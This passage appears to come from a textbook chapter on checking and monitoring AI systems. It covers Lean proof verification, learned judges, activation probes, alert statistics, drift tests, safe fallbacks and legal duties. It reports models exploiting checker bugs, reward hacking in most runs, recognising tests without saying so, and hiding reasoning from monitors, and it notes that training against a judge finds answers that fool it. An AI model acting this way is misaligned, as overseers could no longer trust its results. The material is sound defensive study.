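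A user who wants a common divisor can run Euclid's algorithm, so this experiment is a demonstration of the training methods. Certificates are more useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check.

### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked down to the basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel does the checking.

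No person could read 17 million lines in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The communities confirmed four things:

1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
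2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without this check, a proof could assume its own conclusion as an extra axiom and go unnoticed. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

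None of this required trusting Alpöge or the model. It doesn't matter how often the model gets other problems wrong or whether it would find the same proof again.

### When the checker has a bug

A trusted checker can be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. A second checker, nanoda, examined that part, but the week-old version Kumar used had a different bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel within an hour of receiving a report that isolated its bug.

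In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI search had found further bugs in the kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. This answers part of Paulson's objection, though the bugs were found by deliberately looking for them.

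Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that everything it accepts is consistent with set theory. Users must still trust set theory, the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, and the official kernel, which checked con-leche's proof. A version in another language, con-ron, guards against compiler bugs, because the two compilers are unlikely to share a bug. Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

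Breitner, who supervised the work, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly told to. But a model trained to satisfy a checker gets the same reward for exploiting a bug as for a real proof, so the checker has to withstand deliberate attack.

### What the specification leaves out

A checker verifies only what is in its specification. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a short formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

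That slip is fairly harmless, because a sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement. A worse problem is a formal statement that is true but weaker than the reader thinks. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. The post estimates that for about 38 of 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily assume so.

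The written argument may also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Lean code still proves its own formal statement, but it does not confirm the written argument.

The shop could use a program to check each refund its assistant proposes. The program would look up the order and confirm that the parcel arrived within the last 14 days and that the customer didn't pay with a voucher. Only then would it pay the refund and send the sentence that promises it. This would prevent forbidden refunds to the 60 voucher customers. But if the policy also excludes opened software and nobody wrote that rule into the program, the program would approve those refunds. The assistant could also promise a refund in its own words, without proposing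 one to the program.

### Tests, and tasks without a cheap checker

Developers often use tests to check code that a model writes. Suppose a model's program for calculating partial refunds passes 300 tests. If the model could see the tests, it might have written code that handles only those cases. If the shop chose the tests at random after the model had finished, the rule of three bounds the share of wrong results at 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but an error on 1 order in 100,000 would probably go unnoticed. A formal proof that the program is correct would cover every order.

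For many requests, nobody can write the specification. If a customer asks which kettle would suit an elderly parent, no program can confirm that the advice is good. When an agent carries out a long task, a program can check that each of its 200 actions was permitted, but together the actions may still leave the customer's account in the wrong state. Checking the final result might take as long as redoing the task.

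### Learned checkers and debate

For these tasks, the checker can be another neural network. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) set up a game in which one network learns to produce evidence and another learns to judge it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) showed that playing this game well does not ensure a valid proof system, and introduced new protocols with more rounds or more provers.

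In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In theory, an ideal debate could let the judge settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take far too long. Results with real models are more modest. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which judges did better with debate than when a single model argued its case, but only slightly better than they did without help.

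A checker that can err in unknown ways is no longer guaranteed to be sound against every prover. Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish a verifier's expected loss, its average error over a distribution of inputs, from its worst-case loss. Training on labelled examples usually reduces the expected loss. A code verifier trained this way may be right about most programs, but a prover could still fool it with particular faulty ones.

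Suppose a learned judge wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the bad answers in a test. If a model tries 500 different bad answers, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 per cent. Training a model against the judge automatically searches for answers that pass in this way. With 20 rounds of Freivalds' check, the probability that at least one of 500 bad answers passes would be about 0.05 per cent.

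Repeating Freivalds' check works because each round uses fresh random numbers. A learned judge that scores long answers higher will do so every time, so running it again adds little.

A fallible checker can still be sound if someone can bound its errors. Zhang and colleagues study a person who questions a language model about a claim and accepts the claim only after it passes enough checks. Suppose a false claim passes each check with probability at most one half, including the person's own mistakes. The probability that it passes ten checks is then at most about 0.1 per cent. But if a true claim passes each check 98 per cent of the time, it passes all ten only 82 per cent of the time, and would pass 20 only 67 per cent of the time.

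The limit of one half must hold whatever the model outputs. Random checks can ensure this for some tasks. If a conference schedule breaks one of its 200 requirements, checking one requirement at random has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the violation, however persuasive the model's defence of the schedule is. Nobody has a comparable bound for a language model acting as judge. When Zhang and colleagues used such a judge in simulations on difficult exam questions, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

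Fallible graders can still support claims about a model's average score. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes how a model's owner can prove this score to an auditor. To detect an overstatement of one percentage point, the auditor would grade on the order of 100 outputs instead of 10,000. The method works even if the owner's and the auditor's graders disagree, provided the overstatement is more than twice their average disagreement.

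If the shop uses a learned judge, it should therefore measure how often the judge accepts randomly chosen bad answers from the current assistant. It needs to repeat the measurement whenever it changes the assistant, especially if it has trained the assistant to satisfy the judge.

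## Monitoring inputs and outputs in operation

A program can check an order date before paying a refund, but no program can check every sentence the shop's assistant writes. The shop can still use a *monitor*, a component that inspects inputs, internal activity or outputs during use and raises an alert or blocks the input or output. A monitor works on whatever customers send, so nobody has to predict the inputs. But monitors also make mistakes, and an alert protects a customer only if it leads to a useful response.

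### What to watch

In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) advise developers to list every place where data enters the system, leaves it or passes between its parts, and to put a monitor wherever a failure could break a requirement. If customers can attach photographs, for example, the shop may need to monitor those as well as the text, because a message like "it arrived like this" means little without the picture.

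| What the monitor reads | Example at the shop | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The share of messages about refunds | New topics and changes in the mix | Wrong answers to ordinary questions |
| Internal activations | Numbers from one layer of the model | Unfamiliar inputs, and patterns that accompanied earlier failures | Failures that resemble normal activity |
| Outputs | Each reply, which a second model reads | False promises and garbled text | Errors that only the order record would reveal |
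| Outcomes | Complaints and disputed refunds | Any failure that somebody notices | Failures that nobody reports |

Outcomes are the best evidence of failure, but they arrive late. A customer may not discover for three weeks that a promised refund isn't coming. The other signals are available immediately, but they are surrogates, which tend to accompany failures but don't prove that one has occurred.

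### Detectors that read activations

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activations. A common way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to measure how far a new list lies from the lists that familiar inputs produced:

1. Run several thousand familiar conversations through the model and record the activations at one layer, at the last token of the customer's message.
2. Calculate the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together.
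3. For a new input with activations z, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).
4. Calculate the same distance for familiar conversations that were not part of steps 1 and 2, and set a threshold that only 0.5 per cent of them exceed.
5. In operation, raise an alert whenever an input exceeds the threshold.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The formula becomes

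d² = (z₁² − 1.8z₁z₂ + z₂²)/0.19.

An input with activations (2, 2) scores 4.2, and one with (2, −2) scores 80. The two inputs are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but the two activations usually rise together, so the second combination is much more unusual. If familiar inputs follow a bell curve, 0.5 per cent of them score above 10.6. With the alert threshold set at that score, only (2, −2) of these two inputs raises an alert.

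This detector responds to unfamiliarity rather than error. It may flag the first customer who writes in Welsh, even if the assistant answers correctly. It may also fail to flag a voucher conversation that looks like any other refund request.

A *probe* looks for one particular kind of behaviour instead. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a probe for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a task's grader without doing the task as intended. The researchers took the difference between average activations on two sets of simple code examples and used it as a direction. They score a new input by how far its activations lie along that direction, which takes very little computation. To find out what the direction represented, they looked for internet text with high scores and found, for example, a passage about computers that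 are fast only when somebody runs the speed test.

Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that a language model missed when reading the written reasoning, and that they worked well beyond their training data. However, the setting was much easier than the shop's in one respect, because the probes had plenty of cases to find. Three open models hacked the reward in 50 to 96 per cent of runs on three benchmarks.

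The shop could train a probe on past false promises if it had enough of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to do without labelled examples by choosing single neurons based on the text that activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

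### Choosing a signal, and how well one worked

A signal can have tidy mathematics and still be useless for detecting failures. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, examined a tempting one, which compares how surprising each chosen token was with how surprising the model's own probabilities implied it would be on average:

D = log p(token) + H,

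where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If the decoder samples from those same probabilities, D averages zero whether the text is right or wrong. When a model gets stuck repeating a sentence, it gives each next token a probability close to 1, so log p and H are both close to zero, and so is D. The signal is flattest during the failure it is supposed to reveal.

On artificial token streams, a monitor that used this signal raised an alarm on 63 per cent of healthy streams but only 42 per cent of confident loops. The researchers replaced it with a score that combines unusual uncertainty with how much recent text repeats word for word. The new score caught all the loops and raised no alarms on healthy streams, though the researchers had built the streams to isolate this difference.

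Real text was harder to monitor, as the researchers found when they ran a small reasoning model on 100 school mathematics problems. At first the new monitor also flagged about 94 per cent of all answers, because they had set the normal level of the score too low. After they recalibrated it on good answers, about 60 per cent of the flagged answers were failures, compared with 38 per cent of all answers. These figures and the reported correlation of about 0.3 between alarms and failures imply that the monitor caught roughly half of the failures and flagged about a fifth of the good answers.

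### Most alerts are false

A monitor with those rates would be unusable at the shop. If 100 of the month's 1,000,000 conversations contained a forbidden promise, it would catch about 50 of them and raise about 200,000 false alerts.

Suppose the shop has a much better monitor, which reads each reply and catches 90 per cent of failures (its *recall*) while flagging only 0.5 per cent of good conversations. In a month it produces

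100 × 0.90 = 90 real alerts

999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 false alerts

5,090 alerts in total, of which 90/5,090 ≈ 1.8 per cent are real.

The monitor is rarely wrong about a given conversation, but good conversations outnumber bad ones by 9,999 to 1, so even a small error rate on the good ones produces far more false alerts than real ones. At two minutes per alert, staff will spend about 170 hours a month on them, roughly one full-time job. Only about one alert in 57 will be a real failure, so the person reviewing them may well stop reading carefully.

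To make half of the alerts real without losing recall, the shop would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.5 per cent to 0.009 per cent. It is usually easier to add a slower, more expensive reviewer that reads only the flagged conversations. If this reviewer keeps 95 per cent of the real alerts and 2 per cent of the false ones, about 186 alerts reach the staff, and 46 per cent of them are real. Overall recall falls slightly, to 85.5 per cent. The 2 per cent figure has to be measured on flagged conversations, because the good conversations among them are the ones that look most like failures.

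### Failures that raise no alert

The shop can't tell from the 90 confirmed alerts how many failures the monitor missed. They might be 90 out of 100 failures or 90 out of 1,000. If the number of confirmed alerts halves next month, the assistant may have improved, or it may be phrasing the promise in a new way that the monitor doesn't recognise. The shop can distinguish these two cases only by reading conversations that the monitor did not flag.

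This requires reading many conversations. If the monitor missed 10 failures among 994,910 unflagged conversations, a random sample of 30,000 would contain none of them about 74 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, a clean sample of that size shows only that the monitor missed at most about 100 failures, with 95 per cent confidence. If it caught 90, its recall could be as low as 90/190, or 47 per cent.

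The shop can use stratified sampling again, reading more of the suspicious conversations and scaling up the result for each group. Suppose 20,000 conversations scored just below the monitor's threshold. The shop reads 5,000 of them and finds 2 failures, which gives an estimate of 8 for the group. It also reads 10,000 of the remaining 974,910 and finds none. The estimated total is 8 missed failures, so the estimated recall is 90/98, or 92 per cent.

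That estimate is unreliable because the clean sample of 10,000 is still consistent with up to 292 failures in the large group. If the monitor scores voucher conversations as perfectly normal, all 60 voucher conversations will be in that group. The shop should therefore not group conversations by the monitor's score alone. It can also sample by topic, product, language and the age of the policy involved, and give extra weight to conversations that later led to a complaint.

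Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend storing logs from every monitored part of the system, along with the monitor's results, so that developers can later study failures the monitor missed and recalibrate it at set intervals. Developers could not do this with a log of alerts alone.

### Detecting drift while it happens

The monitors described so far check one conversation at a time. A gradual change in the traffic may not make any single conversation look odd, so the shop also needs a test that combines evidence from many conversations.

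The obvious approach is to run an ordinary significance test every day at the 5 per cent level. But each test then has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one in 30 days is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79 per cent.

If the shop pools all the data so far, the daily results become correlated and false alarms come more slowly, but an ordinary test will still cross its threshold by chance if the shop keeps testing for long enough. The 5 per cent false alarm rate applies to a single test on a sample whose size the tester fixed in advance.

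An *e-process* remains valid however often the shop looks at it. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose staff read 100 random conversations a day, and refunds normally account for at most 5 per cent of them. Let a be 1 for a refund conversation and 0 for any other. Starting from £1, the shop multiplies its imaginary stake after each conversation by

1 + λ(a − 0.05),

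where λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 1, a refund conversation multiplies the stake by 1.95 and any other conversation multiplies it by 0.95. If the refund share really is 5 per cent, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1,

so the game is fair and the stake has no tendency to grow on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem about such games, says that the chance of the stake ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the shop checks it after every conversation for ever. If the refund share doubles to 10 per cent, the stake's logarithm rises by about 0.0206 per conversation, so it reaches £20 after about 145 conversations, or a day and a half.

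A long-running alarm based on the stake can come late because the stake usually shrinks while nothing changes. If the share stays at 5 per cent for 60 days and then doubles, the stake typically has to grow back from about e^(−92) pounds, so the alarm comes more than six weeks late.

*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

S_new = max(0, S_old + log(1 + λ(a − 0.05))).

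The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold τ. In exchange, the shop loses the promise that a false alarm will probably never happen. Given enough time, CUSUM will raise one, but the average wait is at least e^τ conversations if the 5 per cent limit holds throughout. The threshold therefore trades false alarms against delay:

| Average wait for a false alarm, at least | Threshold τ | Typical delay after the share doubles |
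|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.0 | 390 conversations (4 days) |
| 1 year | 10.5 | 510 conversations (5 days) |
| 10 years | 12.8 | 620 conversations (6 days) |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only about one more day. Small changes take far longer to detect. If the refund share rises from 5 to 6 per cent, CUSUM needs about 10,600 conversations, or three and a half months, at the one-year threshold, even with λ tuned for that change.

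These figures assume that the expected share is at most 5 per cent at every step, whatever happened at earlier steps. If refund questions reach 8 per cent every Monday, the test may raise an alarm on a normal Monday. Ettifouri and colleagues had a similar problem, because their score at each token depends on the preceding text. They therefore measured the false-alarm rate of their CUSUM monitor instead of relying on the theorem, and the rate stayed above the nominal 5 per cent.

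The shop could run the same test on the failures its staff find, but these are so rare that the test would be slow. If the failure rate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a CUSUM on 100 audited conversations a day would take about 75 days to detect the change at the one-year threshold, and customers would receive some 2,500 false promises in that time. Confirmed alerts from the monitor would rise from 3 a day to 30, which would be obvious within a day or two, as long as the monitor still detected the failures.

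### What happens after an alert

If the shop's monitor runs overnight and staff read its alerts in the morning, every customer will already have received the false promise. The shop will learn about the failure and may be able to apologise, but it will be too late to prevent it.

To prevent failures, the shop has to hold each reply until the monitor has checked it. The shop can replace a blocked reply with a fixed sentence such as "A colleague will check whether we can refund this order", which can't break the refund rule because it doesn't promise a refund. With 90 per cent recall, about 10 forbidden promises a month would reach customers instead of 100, but about 5,000 customers would wait for a colleague unnecessarily.

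Those customers make up most of the roughly seven handovers an hour, day and night. A person can be a good fallback only if they are on duty, have the whole conversation and have enough time to act. That may be realistic for a refund but not for a vehicle about to hit a wall.

Another option is to have the model try again. When the monitor in the experiment by Ettifouri and colleagues raised an alarm, their system deleted the most recent tokens and resumed with different sampling settings, sometimes adding a reminder to re-check the previous step. Some such change is essential with a deterministic decoder, because otherwise it would produce the same tokens again. On 100 problems, the accuracy of the more heavily compressed version of the model rose from 63 to 69 per cent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.18), and the number of tokens rose by 28 per cent. A retry may also fail in the same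 way as the first attempt, so it is not a safe fallback on its own.

Control engineers use a stronger arrangement for machines, called the *Simplex design*. A complex controller that nobody can verify runs the machine in normal operation. A verified switch hands control to a simple, verified controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe.

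The shop's warehouse cart could work this way. Suppose a network steers it and sets its speed, a governor limits it to 1.1 metres a second, and the simple controller just brakes, at 1 metre per second squared. From full speed, the cart stops in

1.1²/(2 × 1) = 0.605 metres.

The switch checks the distance to the nearest fixed obstacle ten times a second, and the cart can travel 0.11 metres between checks. So the switch must brake whenever the obstacle is closer than 0.72 metres. If the distance is at least 0.72 metres at one check, it will be at least 0.61 metres at the next, which still leaves room to stop.

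This argument holds for every possible output of the network, because it depends only on the comparison with 0.72, an accurate distance sensor, the governor and working brakes. If the brakes wear until they can slow the cart at only 0.8 metres per second squared, the cart needs 0.76 metres to stop and can hit the obstacle even if the switch works correctly.

However accurate a monitor is, it gives no guarantee without a safe fallback. Suppose a software agent is moving customer records to a new database and a monitor stops it halfway. The records may then be split between the two databases, which could be worse than letting the agent finish. The team would need a snapshot of the data and would have to test beforehand that it can be restored. It would also have to run the monitor before each irreversible step, because restoring a snapshot can't undo actions such as sending an email.

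A safe fallback also doesn't help if the monitor never triggers it. The cart's switch compares two numbers, and engineers can prove it does this correctly. The shop's output monitor is another learned model, so the shop has to keep measuring how much blocking outputs lowers the failure rate.

### Monitors at AI laboratories

The large laboratories now combine several monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers that monitor its internal traffic. Activation probes form the lowest layer, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. The order suggests that, as in the shop's two stages, tests that use little compute run on most of the traffic and more intensive ones run on what remains. OpenAI evaluates the system on simulated attacks and recorded incidents. Tests on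 recorded incidents can show whether the monitors would catch the same failures again. OpenAI also audits current traffic, which can reveal kinds of failure that nobody has recorded.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates monitoring after the event from interventions that block an action. The blocking measures include classifiers in internal deployments, reviews of proposed code changes, and sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach. A sandbox limits the damage even when no monitor raises an alert.

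Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less complete. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both findings make the need for monitors that read activations more urgent.

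Someone has to decide in advance what a probe should look for. Anthropic has also developed tools that translate activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a list of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

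During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a conversation as a test without writing that it did. The researchers had to support these findings with other methods, because training doesn't explicitly reward a description for being faithful or readable, and a fluent description could mislead its reader.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. But nobody can directly measure how many unknown failures a monitor based on translated activations would catch. Such a monitor can catch failures that other monitors miss, but a developer should not remove a sandbox or human approval step just because the translated activations look harmless.

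The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (December 2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

### Legal duties

In some fields, monitoring after release is a legal duty. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up monitoring in proportion to the risks, and to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, and the article makes no exception for networks with frozen weights. Under Article 73, providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them and sooner in the most severe cases.

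The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. It also proposed replacing a planned compulsory template for the monitoring plan with guidance. A provider should therefore take its start date from the amended Act, not the 2024 version. An ordinary refund assistant is not a listed high-risk use, so Article 72 would not normally apply to the shop.

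The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses the problem by regulating changes to devices. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device seek approval for future changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The guidance is not binding, but a maker who wants to make a planned change without a new application must follow the plan the FDA authorised.

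Suppose a network reads heart scans, and its maker expects hospitals to buy new scanners. The plan could allow retraining on images from those scanners, provided that the new version detects at least 92 per cent of cases in a fixed test and does no worse on images from the old scanners. It would also specify how the maker will monitor performance after the update and when to return to the previous version. The plan wouldn't cover changing the network to diagnose a different disease, for which the maker would probably need a new application.
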